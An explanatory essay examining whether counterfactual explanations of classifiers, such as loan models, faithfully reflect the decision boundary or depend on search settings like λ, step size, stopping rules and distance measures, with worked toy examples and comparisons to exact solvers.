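# Are minimal-change explanations faithful to a model's decision boundary, or artefacts of the search that finds them?

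## What a minimal-change explanation is and how it is computed

A bank uses a computer model to refuse a loan, and tells the applicant that the model would have approved it if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This is a minimal-change explanation, which most of the literature calls a counterfactual explanation. It explains the model's decision by giving an input close to the original that the model classifies differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) used the loan example to introduce the method from which most later ones descend. The paper credits an earlier method that removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages "adult".

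Minimal-change explanations are appealing because they do not require describing the inside of the model. A modern neural network may contain millions of numbers that interact in ways no applicant could follow. The statement about income is only about how the model's decision depends on one fact about the applicant when every other fact is held constant, not about what causes what in the world outside the model.

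A program usually finds the £45,000 figure by gradient search, taking repeated small steps in whatever direction most improves some objective. The answer depends on the model, but it may also depend on where the program started, when it stopped and how its designers measured the size of a change. So minimal-change explanations could be faithful to the model's decision boundary or artefacts of the search. Two explanations of one refusal can disagree because one search failed, stopping before it reached the smallest change. They can also disagree when neither search failed, either because the searches measured change differently, and so solved different problems, or because several changes are equally small and each search found a different one.

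### Score, boundary and gradient

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a class. Most classifiers work in two stages. A scoring function f turns the input into a number, the score, and a threshold then turns the score into a class. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) write out these stages separately in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. A score of 0 usually corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

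Suppose a lender's model looks at three features and computes

score = 3·income + 2·savings + 1·years in job + constant

The features are standardised: the lender measures each from its average, in units of its own typical spread, so that one unit of income and one unit of savings are comparably large differences between applicants. The model approves anyone who scores 0 or above. One applicant scores −6. (The constant drops out of every calculation about changes, so its value doesn't matter.)

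Raising this applicant's income by 2 units raises the score by 3 × 2 = 6, to 0, and the model approves. The change is *valid*, meaning that the model returns the other class for the changed input. A rise of 1 unit would leave the score at −3 and would not be valid. Many other changes also bring the score to 0, and which one counts as the smallest depends on the measure of size.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. For this lender, it is every combination of income, savings and years in job that scores exactly 0. With three features, these combinations form a plane. A neural network's boundary is generally not flat.

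The gradient of the score lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. For the toy lender it is (3, 2, 1) for every applicant, so a single division would be enough to find the minimal change. In a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, and its value at the applicant's position describes only the immediate neighbourhood, so the search has to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

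### The objective

Stated plainly, the task is to find, among all inputs x' that receive the desired class, the one at the smallest distance d(x, x') from the original input x. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of the field, begin with this form. It is awkward for gradient search, because a class label jumps from "refused" to "approved" with no slope in between to follow. Wachter and colleagues therefore work with the score and fold the requirement into the quantity to minimise:

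λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here y' is the target score, which for the lender is 0. The first term, the prediction term, is the squared gap between the candidate's score and the target. The second is the distance between the candidate and the original. A larger weight λ penalises missing the target more heavily relative to distance.

Formally, the program minimises this expression over x' while maximising it over λ. If a candidate misses the target, raising λ increases the objective without limit, so the solution is the candidate exactly on target with the smallest distance. The two formulations therefore agree in principle. In practice, programs use a finite λ and raise it in stages until the score is close enough to the target.

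Suppose only the applicant's income can change, and distance is the number of units by which it changes. The objective for a rise of a units is then λ(3a − 6)² + a, and calculus gives the value of a that minimises this objective for each λ.

| λ | Best rise in income | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −6 |
| 0.1 | 1.444 | −1.667 |
| 1 | 1.944 | −0.167 |
| 10 | 1.994 | −0.017 |

At λ = 0.02 the best option is to change nothing, which leaves the applicant refused. As λ grows, the best change approaches the 2 units needed to flip the decision but never reaches them, so at every finite λ the applicant is still refused, though by a shrinking margin. A programmer can either accept a score within some tolerance of the target or set the target slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.1 instead of 0, the best change first becomes valid when λ reaches about 1.67, where it is a rise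 of exactly 2 units.

### The search loop

The most common search starts with x' equal to x and a small λ. The program computes the gradient of the objective at x' and moves x' a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. After several steps, it runs the model on x' and checks the class. If the class has not changed, the program raises λ and continues. If the class has changed, the program either stops or records the point and keeps searching for a closer one.

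This example uses the applicant at −6, with λ = 1, a target of 0 and a step size of 0.01, and again only income changes. The prediction term initially has a slope of 2 × (−6) × 3 = −36 along income, so the first step raises income by 0.36 and the score to −4.92. The slope of the prediction term is now −29.52. The distance term adds 1 for every further unit of income, so the total slope is −28.52. The second step therefore raises income by 0.285 and the score to −4.06. The steps keep shrinking until the search settles at the income increase of 1.944 shown in the table. The applicant is still refused at that point, and λ is then increased.

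Wachter and colleagues started each run from random values of x' rather than from x, because they worried about local minima (points from which every small step makes the objective worse, although a better point exists elsewhere). They kept the best result, and suggested that the different end points could serve as a set of diverse explanations. They called the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, "relatively unimportant". They used ADAM throughout and reported that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well.

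These two remarks are in some tension. If runs from different starting values end in different places, then the explanation depends partly on something other than the model and the objective. One can offer the applicant the different end points as options, but some of them may be places where the search got stuck.

Later software varies this method considerably. Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances*, the documentation for the widely known explanation library Alibi, describes a search that starts at the original input and tries a broad range of weights, λ, to find where valid changes exist. It then narrows the range by repeated halving and returns the closest acceptable point found. (Seldon applies λ to the distance; in the convention of Wachter and colleagues, the sweep runs from λ = 10 upwards.) By default the search aims for a probability of 1 for the new class, and with the tolerance of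 0.05 in the documentation's example, it accepts only points with a probability of at least 0.95. The smallest change it finds that meets this threshold may be much larger than the smallest change that flips the decision.

rocelib, another open-source library, also starts at the original input, but its version keeps the weight on distance fixed and stops as soon as the probability passes 0.5 by a hair. It does not go back to look for anything closer. And SLDS LMU's *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, a set of university lecture slides, teaches the method with an optimiser that uses no gradients at all. All three present their procedure as the method of Wachter and colleagues or as a version of it. "Wachter's method", then, names an objective more than it names a search, and a reader who learns only that an explanation came from it does not yet know which search produced it.

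*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) uses the term hill-climbing for searches that improve the objective step by step. Hill-climbing works well on a flat boundary like the lender's, but on a neural network it may fail to find a valid change. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods, including Wachter's, on data that include COMPAS (records of US defendants, used to predict reoffending) and a set of credit records. It drew up to 50 people with an unfavourable prediction from each dataset. Wachter's method found a valid change for all of them when the model was linear, but for 74% on COMPAS and 70% on the credit data when the model was a small neural network.

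Valid changes existed in the missing cases, but the search failed to find them. DiCE, a rival method that also follows gradients, found one for everyone in the sample on the same two networks. The settings may partly explain the failure, since Ahmed and colleagues used each method's published defaults without tuning. But an applicant who receives no explanation, or a wrong one, is unlikely to be able to adjust the settings.

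### The distance

For d, Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes in all features (the L1 distance) after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x') = Σₖ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income, ignoring the sign. For five incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000, the median is £30,000. The gaps are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £70,000, so the MAD is £10,000. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 is then a distance of 1.5 MADs.

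Dividing by the MAD puts features with different units on one scale. Without it, a pound of income would count as much as a year of employment. It also makes a change of a given size count for less in features that vary widely from person to person than in features that hardly vary. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would do something similar, but outliers distort it. For the five incomes above, it is about £29,000, almost entirely because one person earns £100,000. The MAD would stay at £10,000 even if that person earned £1 million.

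Another reason Wachter and colleagues chose the sum of absolute changes is that it tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to put into a sentence. They tried the distance on a small network that predicts diabetes risk from eight measurements, asking what would bring each person's risk score to 0.5. For one woman, the answer was changing only her insulin reading, to 154.3; for another, it was a glucose reading of 158.3 and an insulin reading of 160.5.

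For the lender, we take the MAD as the typical spread that defines each unit. Changes measured in these units are already divided by the MAD, so the distance is the sum of their absolute values, and the income explanation has size 2.

The formula fails for a yes-or-no feature if more than half the people in the data share the same answer, because the feature's MAD is then 0 and the formula divides by it. Gradient search also treats yes-or-no features as if they could take values between or beyond yes and no. Wachter and colleagues avoided this second problem by fixing the feature at each permitted value in turn, searching over the other features, and keeping the closest result.

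### What people use them for

One use of minimal-change explanations is to contest a decision. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit standing too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, reports that she is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. In the judgment, the court rejected both a bare formula and a description of every computational step as too hard to follow. It added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The judgment does not prescribe a technique, but a minimal-change explanation closely fits that description.

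A person contesting a decision needs to know whether it depended on a particular feature. Wachter and colleagues point out that, under distances like theirs, an explanation that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race. They add that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, since it covers only some of the things on which the decision depends.

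Other people want advice on how to get a different decision, which the literature calls recourse. Verma and colleagues imagine an applicant, Alice, who could get her mortgage with another $10,000 of income. Recommending a rise of $50,000 would be accurate but not much help. Recourse assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when Alice comes back. It also has to leave out what she cannot change, such as her age. This can work against the first use because, as SLDS LMU warn, a search that may never alter ethnicity, since nobody can act on it, could also hide a racial bias in the model.

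Developers look for shortcuts, features that happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data but are otherwise unrelated to it. Verma and colleagues cite an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes detecting shortcuts by comparing an image with its minimally changed version. If the label flips when the search has altered something that should not matter, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. But if the alteration reflects how the optimiser searches rather than what the classifier has learned, the developer will repair the wrong thing.

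The same search can also produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the model get them wrong.

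## What it means for such an explanation to be faithful

An applicant who contests a refusal on the strength of a minimal-change explanation, or a developer who uses one to look for shortcuts, relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The model gives the changed input another class.
2. No smaller change does so.
3. What must change for the output to change is what the output depends on.

The conclusion is that the explanation shows what the model relied on.

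Anyone who can run the model can check premise 1 by running it once. The check should use the exact figures the applicant receives, since rounding can move a point back across the boundary.

Premise 2 is harder because it concerns every closer input, and for a feature like income there are infinitely many. Even if the model refuses a million closer inputs, it might still approve another, and only a proof can rule this out. For the toy lender, the proof is short. Changes of i, s and y units in income, savings and years in job raise the score by 3i + 2s + y, which is never more than 3(|i| + |s| + |y|). The applicant needs 6 more points, so the absolute changes must add up to at least 2, and raising income by 2 units provides exactly 6 points. For a neural network, the proof requires an exact solver, a program that can establish that no smaller change flips the decision.

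The proof also assumes a way of measuring distance, and Premise 2 is neither true nor false until someone chooses one. If the lender uses straight-line length (L2) instead of adding up the changes (L1), the smallest change raises income by 1.29 units, savings by 0.86 and years in job by 0.43. That change has a length of 1.60, compared with 2 for raising income alone.

Premise 3 sounds like a truism, but two very simple models show that it is false as it stands.

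### Either feature, or both

Suppose one lender approves anyone with a permanent job or a guarantor, and another approves only people with both. Distance is the number of features that change.

| Rule | Applicant has | Decision | Smallest change that flips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job or guarantor | neither | refused | gain a job, or gain a guarantor |
| Job or guarantor | both | approved | lose both |
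| Job and guarantor | neither | refused | gain both |
| Job and guarantor | job only | refused | gain a guarantor |
| Job and guarantor | both | approved | lose the job, or lose the guarantor |

Under the "or" rule, a program that returns a single explanation for the refusal has to pick one feature, say the job. The lender would indeed have approved this applicant with a permanent job, but it would also have approved them with a guarantor, and the applicant isn't told that. If an applicant has both, removing either one alone leaves the approval in place, so someone who tests one feature at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

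The "and" rule produces a different omission. An applicant with only a job learns that they needed a guarantor. The explanation leaves out the job, although the guarantor would have been useless without it.

Lawyers know this problem from the "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. Each passes the test if the fire needed both, but neither passes if either alone would have been enough. In the second case, two earlier definitions that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl still count each as a cause, while his modified definition counts only the pair as a cause and each event as part of it. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right. So premise 3 relies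 on a notion of dependence that is in dispute for rules as simple as "job or guarantor".

Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that counterfactual explanations apply only the but-for test and therefore miss two kinds of case. One is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough on their own, as with the applicant who has both a job and a guarantor. This part of the objection seems too strong, because a search that is allowed to change two features at once finds the pair.

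The other is preemption, where one cause acts before a backup cause can. Suppose a program checks whether an applicant has a job, and checks for a guarantor only if there is no job. When an applicant has both, the job produces the approval and the program never checks for the guarantor. No search over inputs could discover the order of the checks, because the program makes the same decision as the "or" rule for every possible applicant. A minimal-change explanation can therefore at best be faithful to which decisions a model makes, not to the steps by which it makes them.

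An explanation can also omit relevant features when there is only one smallest change. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a model that approves when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, where each feature is 0 or 1. An applicant with all three features scores 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 0.2 and flips the decision, while setting only x₂ or only x₃ to 0 leaves the score at 0.5, which is still enough for approval. The smallest change is therefore to set x₁ to 0, and this explanation does not show that approval also requires at least one of x₂ and x₃.

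Half of premise 3 still holds. If a change really is the smallest that flips the class, every feature in it matters. If one did not, restoring its original value would make the change smaller and leave the class flipped, which contradicts premise 2. This is why a change of race in an explanation counts as evidence that race mattered.

A poor search can produce an explanation that changes features the model ignores. Suppose a lender's records include age, but its model doesn't use it. A search that starts from random values and stops as soon as the decision flips may return a point whose age still differs from the applicant's. The applicant could reasonably read this as age discrimination. Restoring each changed feature in turn and rerunning the model would show that the change in age was unnecessary.

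### Necessary and sufficient features

Mothilal and Tan describe the omissions in terms of necessity and sufficiency. They call a feature's value necessary for a decision if changing it alone can flip the decision, and sufficient if keeping it fixed guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Minimal-change explanations are meant to identify necessary values. For the applicant refused under the "or" rule, lacking a job and lacking a guarantor are each necessary for the refusal, but only the two together are sufficient.

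Mothilal and Tan tested both properties on income and credit data, using 200 people from each dataset. They took the three features ranked highest by LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring feature importance. For each of these features, they searched for valid changes that altered only that feature, and for valid changes that could alter anything else. On German credit records with 20 features, altering a top feature alone produced a valid change less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Altering only features outside the top three worked almost every time. So a decision can depend on many features without any single one being necessary or sufficient.

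Their measurements also depend on the search, so a weakness in the search can look like a property of the model. On one loan dataset, a search in the style of Wachter and colleagues often failed to find several different valid changes once the researchers fixed the most important feature. This made the feature look more sufficient than it did when they used DiCE, a method designed to return varied answers.

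In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved how the two kinds of explanation are related. An irreducible change is a set of features that can flip the decision if altered together, but not if only some of them are altered. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision, when no smaller part of the set does. Each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every irreducible change, and would no longer do so if any feature were removed from it. The same holds with the two terms swapped.

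In the model with x₁, x₂ and x₃, the irreducible changes are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, so the sufficient reasons for approval must be {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Someone could work out everything that suffices for the decision from the full list of irreducible changes, but not from the smallest change alone, even with a proof that it is the smallest.

A set of pixels can be sufficient for a classification against a blank background without meeting the stronger requirement of being sufficient against every background. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels in a photograph of a ladybird that was enough for a neural network to recognise the insect when they masked everything else. When they restored a few more pixels from the photograph, the network classified the image as a newt.

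### Four meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" for several claims about a changed input. The weakest is validity, which is premise 1. Nearness is the claim that the changed input is the closest point on the boundary, which adds premise 2. Dependence is the claim that the explanation identifies the features the decision depends on near the original input. Typicality is the claim that the changed input represents what the model has learned about the target class as a whole.

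The toy lender shows that the first three are distinct. Raising income by 3 units is valid but not nearest. Raising it by 2 is nearest under L1, but changes only one of the three features in the score. Raising all three features by 1 unit also brings the score to exactly 0 and covers every feature the model uses, but its L1 size is 3 instead of 2.

The difference between typicality and nearness is clearest in images. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a nine into a seven. The network classified all three results as sevens with high probability, but they looked very different, and the one produced by Wachter and colleagues' method was almost indistinguishable from the original nine. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that validity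 is not enough to determine which explanation is faithful. They define faithfulness as consistency with what the model has learned about the data, which is typicality, and *Counterfactual Training* (2026) adopts the same definition. The average seven would be typical in this sense, but it would reveal little about why the network classified this particular image as a nine.

Other definitions combine several claims. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) counts a changed image as faithful if it is realistic, if the model also assigns the new class to the realistic images immediately around it, and if the change is perpendicular to the boundary. A point exactly on the boundary fails the second condition, because points of the old class lie right next to it. The lender's income explanation also fails the third, because the cosine of the angle between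 the income change and the perpendicular is 0.80 and the definition requires about 1. So an explanation can be provably the nearest and still count as unfaithful under this definition.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that the smallest change may exploit a quirk in the classifier close to one image, and so reveal little about how the classifier behaves more generally. That is a good reason to doubt that the explanation is typical of the classifier's behaviour. But the explanation still correctly describes what would flip this decision, because the quirk is part of the model.

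In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a changed input justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the boundary. In a demonstration with two features, a deliberately simple classifier that was 98% accurate on held-out data assigned a small pocket inside one class's region to the other class, although the pocket contained no training examples of that other class. Laugel and colleagues describe explanations that land in such pockets as the result of artefacts, but these artefacts are in the classifier, so a perfect search would find them too.

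Which claim matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants the smallest change that would get them a loan needs validity and nearness. A person contesting a decision and a developer looking for shortcuts the model has learned both need dependence. The developer may also want typicality, since a flaw that affects only one image may not be worth fixing.

### Faithful and convincing

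None of the four claims requires that an explanation seem reasonable to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning) from its plausibility (how convincing it is to people). Work on minimal-change explanations mostly uses "plausibility" to mean how closely the changed input resembles real data of the target class. The two kinds of plausibility tend to occur together, because a realistic image is easier to believe than one covered in faint noise, but neither is evidence of faithfulness.

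They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that people cannot test faithfulness by judging whether an explanation looks right, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

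Jacovi and Goldberg identify assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The preemption example casts doubt on this assumption, but the test is still useful for explanations meant only to describe a model's decisions. A proven nearest point passes the test, apart from ties, because it depends only on where the boundary lies. Gradient search may fail it. Suppose a second lender uses the cube of the toy lender's score. Cubing never changes whether a score is above or below 0, so the two lenders approve the same people. But with the search settings from the last section, the first step raises income by about 1,400 units instead of 0.36, and a program that stops at the first valid point would return that figure. Optimisers that rescale their steps, such as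 ADAM, avoid this particular failure, but their path still depends on the score's slopes as well as on the boundary.

Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations, but this similarity is a poor test of minimal changes. A lender might approve anyone whose income or savings reach a threshold. If one applicant is short by 1.00 unit of income and 1.01 units of savings, and another by 1.01 and 1.00, they are nearly identical, but the correct explanation is to raise income for the first and savings for the second.

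Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict test somewhere, because any explanation simplifies. They therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows them and proposes scoring an explanation in proportion to the correct predictions it yields about changed cases. Nearness suits this approach because it comes in degrees. If a search returns a change of 2.2 units when 2 would have been enough, its search error is 0.2 units, or 10%. Validity is binary, since the decision either flips or stays the same.

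### Search artefacts, changed questions and ties

Two programs may explain the same refusal with different changes. To test whether the search is responsible, we can keep the model, the applicant and the objective fixed, including the objective's distance, target score and any penalties. We then vary only the search's starting point, optimiser, step size and stopping rule. Any part of the explanation that changes is an artefact of the search.

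If one search returns a 2-unit rise in income for the toy lender's applicant and another returns a 3-unit rise in savings, both changes are valid. But under L1 the savings change is larger than it needs to be, so the second search failed, with a search error of 1 unit.

If the programs use different distances, they solve different problems, and both can be correct. The income change is the right answer under L1, and the change spread over all three features is the right answer under L2. Adding penalties to the objective also changes the problem. Verma and colleagues describe penalties for changing many features and for moving away from the training data. They illustrate the second penalty with two valid changes for one person, where the longer change stays closer to the data. A search with that penalty can correctly return the longer change.

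Software can make it hard to tell whether a difference lies in the question or in the search. Alibi's default target probability of 1 is part of the question, while rocelib's rule of stopping at the first valid point is part of the search. The weight λ can be part of either. If a program raises λ in stages to find the smallest valid change, the stages are part of the search, since the right answer does not depend on them. If it minimises the objective at one chosen value of λ, that value is part of the question.

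Under the "job or guarantor" rule, two searches with the same objective can also return different features without either having failed, because both changes have size 1. The choice of feature is an artefact of the search, but the size of the change and the fact that either feature would suffice are not.

The obvious remedy is to report both. Wachter and colleagues took the ideal explanation to be the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs, but thought several nearby alternatives would often be more informative. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out that the theory behind this phrase, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, concerns all the closest worlds, not just one. In their example, a model approves applicants who have both x₁ and x₂, or who have x₃. For an applicant with only x₁, the full explanation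 is "x₂ or x₃". Computing a full explanation requires finding every tied change, and there can be exponentially or even infinitely many.

If two searches return changes of different sizes under the same distance, the search that returned the larger one has failed to find the smallest change. If the sizes are equal, the changes may be tied for the smallest, or both searches may have stopped equally far from it, and distinguishing these cases requires an exact solver. Even complete agreement between searches is weak evidence that they found the smallest change, because searches that all start at the original input and follow the same gradient can all get stuck in the same place.

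## How far gradient search stops from the nearest boundary point

Gradient search can miss the nearest boundary point even in a model with one feature. An applicant at x = 0 has a score of −6, and the decision boundary is at a score of 0. Moving right raises the score by 2 per unit, so it reaches 0 at x = 3. Moving left lowers the score to −7 at x = −0.5, then raises it by 14 per unit, so it reaches 0 at x = −1. The nearest boundary point is 1 unit to the left, but the score at x = 0 rises to the right, so a gradient search starting there moves right and stops at x = 3.

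The answer is valid, but it has the applicant raise the feature by 3 when lowering it by 1 would have worked. Running the search for longer makes no difference, because x = 3 is a local minimum, where a step to the left loses the approval and a step to the right adds distance. To get from 0 to −1, the search would have to accept a worse objective for more than half a unit before it improved.

Nothing about this model is exotic. A neural network with two hidden units computes it exactly:

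f(x) = −7 + 2·max(0, x + 0.5) + 14·max(0, −x − 0.5)

A unit that outputs max(0, z) is a ReLU, and many modern networks consist largely of ReLUs.

One remedy is to start the search somewhere else, which has its own complications. Another is to add random noise to a converged answer and run the search again, which *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) does if the answer's objective is still above a threshold set by the user. In the one-feature model, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would have to move the search from 3 to below −0.5, which happens about once in 4,300 attempts. To keep the explanation short, *GradCFA* adds noise only to features that the search has already changed. If the nearest boundary point involves other features, the noise does not move the search towards them.

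### λ, step size, iteration limit and stopping rule

The toy lender's boundary is flat, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The search's settings can still make it stop short of the boundary or well past it.

Take λ first, with squared straight-line length as the distance. Write δ for the change, w = (3, 2, 1) for the weights and m = 6 for the points the applicant lacks. The rise in the score is w·δ, and the objective is

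λ(w·δ − m)² + ‖δ‖²

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives δ = λ(m − w·δ)w. So δ is a multiple of w, and solving for the multiple gives

δ = λ·m·w / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

Here ‖w‖² = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. At λ = 1 the score rises by 6 × 14/15 = 5.6 to −0.4, so the applicant is still refused. The shortfall is 6/(1 + 14λ), which falls below 0.01 only when λ exceeds about 43 and never reaches zero for any finite λ. The changes to income, savings and years in job stay in the ratio 3:2:1 for every λ, so on a flat boundary a poor choice of λ makes the explanation invalid without changing which features it includes. On a curved boundary the ratio can also shift.

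The shortfall comes from squaring the gap. Close to the target, the squared gap is almost flat, while the distance term pulls back as strongly as before. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) studies a well-known attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, that avoids this. Its objective has the same form as that of Wachter and colleagues, but the prediction term is the unsquared amount by which the desired class's score trails the highest other score. If only income can change, the lender's version is c(6 − 3a) + a until a reaches 2, where c is the weight and a is the rise in income. Any c above 1/3 puts the minimum on the boundary.

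Step size and stopping rule are best taken together. In the earlier example, with λ = 1 and only income free to change, a step size of 0.01 took the search smoothly to a rise of 1.944 units. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises income by 3.6 units and overshoots the boundary. The next steps go to 0.62, 3.00 and 1.10, and the swings shrink until the search settles at 1.944 again. (Above a step size of 1/9 they would grow instead.) What the applicant hears depends on which point the program keeps:

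| Stopping rule | Rise in income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first valid point | 3.60 | approved |
| Return the last point | 1.94 | refused |
| Return the closest valid point visited | 2.02 | approved |

All three rows use the same model, objective, starting point and path, and only the third answer is close to the true minimum of 2. Yet *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of gradient attacks, reports that many implementations return the last point they reach.

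An iteration limit can also stop a search while it is still improving. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) ran the EAD attack on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With nine rounds of up to 100 steps, the median size of the change was 21.94. With up to 1,000 steps per round, it was 19.19, so the shorter run's median was at least 14% larger than necessary. The success rate rose only from 97.2% to 97.8%, so someone who checked only validity would have noticed almost no difference.

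Alibi, Seldon's explanation library, has all of these settings. By default, it allows 1,000 steps at each value of λ, with a step size that starts at 0.1 and shrinks. It abandons a value of λ after 50 steps in a row without an acceptable point, even if it would have found one on the 60th. Seldon recommends testing the defaults on one's own application and notes that the best λ differs even between inputs from the same dataset.

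Alibi requires a probability of at least 0.95, which makes the change larger even if the search is perfect. If the toy lender's score is the log-odds of approval, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a score of 2.94, so income must rise by 2.98 units instead of 2.

### When the gradient vanishes

Suppose the lender multiplies every score by 100. Nobody's decision changes, but the applicant's score becomes −600, which gives a probability of approval of about 10⁻²⁶¹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, along with its gradient, so a search that follows the probability's gradient never leaves the starting point. Even at the original score of −6, the probability curve is about 100 times flatter than at the boundary.

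Researchers call this gradient masking. The boundary has not moved, but the gradient no longer leads to it. Masking made defences against adversarial examples hard to evaluate, because a network that attacks cannot fool may be robust or may merely have useless gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this point in a 2018 paper on "obfuscated gradients". According to Carlini and colleagues, the paper showed that seven defences accepted at one leading conference that year were vulnerable. When the search is for an explanation, masking would lead it to return no answer or an unnecessarily large change. An applicant could easily read either as a sign that they were nowhere near approval.

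Some attacks partly avoid this problem. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows scores instead of probabilities because this gave better results. Nearly all the best attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested rescale or project the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size. This helps when the gradient is tiny, but not when it is exactly zero or points the wrong way, as in the one-feature model. A decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of thresholds, has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the gradient is undefined.

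### Proving that nothing is nearer

For a decision tree, the nearest approved point is easy to find exactly without gradient search. Each path through the tree ends in a decision, and the applicants who follow that path fill a box, such as "income at least 2 and savings at least 1". A program can find the nearest point in a box by moving each feature that lies outside its permitted range to the edge of that range. For an applicant at 0 on both features, that means raising income by 2 and savings by 1. If the program does this for every approving box, the smallest change it finds is guaranteed to be the minimum. When many trees vote, as in a random forest, the number of box combinations multiplies and the program needs an integer solver, which is software that optimises over whole-number choices and discards whole groups of combinations that cannot beat the best one found. Such a solver also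 handles yes-or-no features naturally.

ReLU networks have a similar structure. Each unit outputs either 0 (off) or its input (on), and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear. The one-feature model has two linear pieces. To the right of −0.5, its score is 2x − 6, which is 0 at x = 3. To the left, it is −14x − 14, which is 0 at x = −1. Comparing the distances from 0 to these two points proves that −1 is nearest, regardless of where the gradient at 0 points.

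A network with 50 hidden units can have about 10¹⁵ combinations of states. Solvers rule out most of them in bulk, but Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU network changes its decision within a given distance is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no method can be fast on every network, though particular networks may be much easier.

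Many exact tools only check whether any input within a given distance receives another class. To find the minimum distance, a program starts with a range that must contain it, checks the midpoint, and keeps the half where the minimum must lie. Ten checks narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000.

Search artefacts can remain even when a verifier is used. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) goes through an input's features in order and, for each one, checks whether the decision could change if it and the features already found irrelevant varied within a fixed distance. If the decision could change, the verifier returns an example, which the paper offers as a counterfactual for that feature. The verifier's answers are proofs, but an example can lie anywhere within the distance, and the order of the features can greatly alter the size and shape of the explanation.

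### The gap against a proven minimum

Carlini and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex to measure how far a good gradient search stops from the true minimum. They trained a small network on MNIST, with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and a second copy that they also trained on adversarial examples. For each of ten images, they sought the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 tasks. The Carlini–Wagner attack supplied a first answer to each task, and Reluplex then narrowed the range containing the true minimum to within 0.001. They measured change by L1 and by L∞, the largest change to any one pixel.

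| Network and distance | Runs finished | Attack's average distance | Proven minimum, average | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

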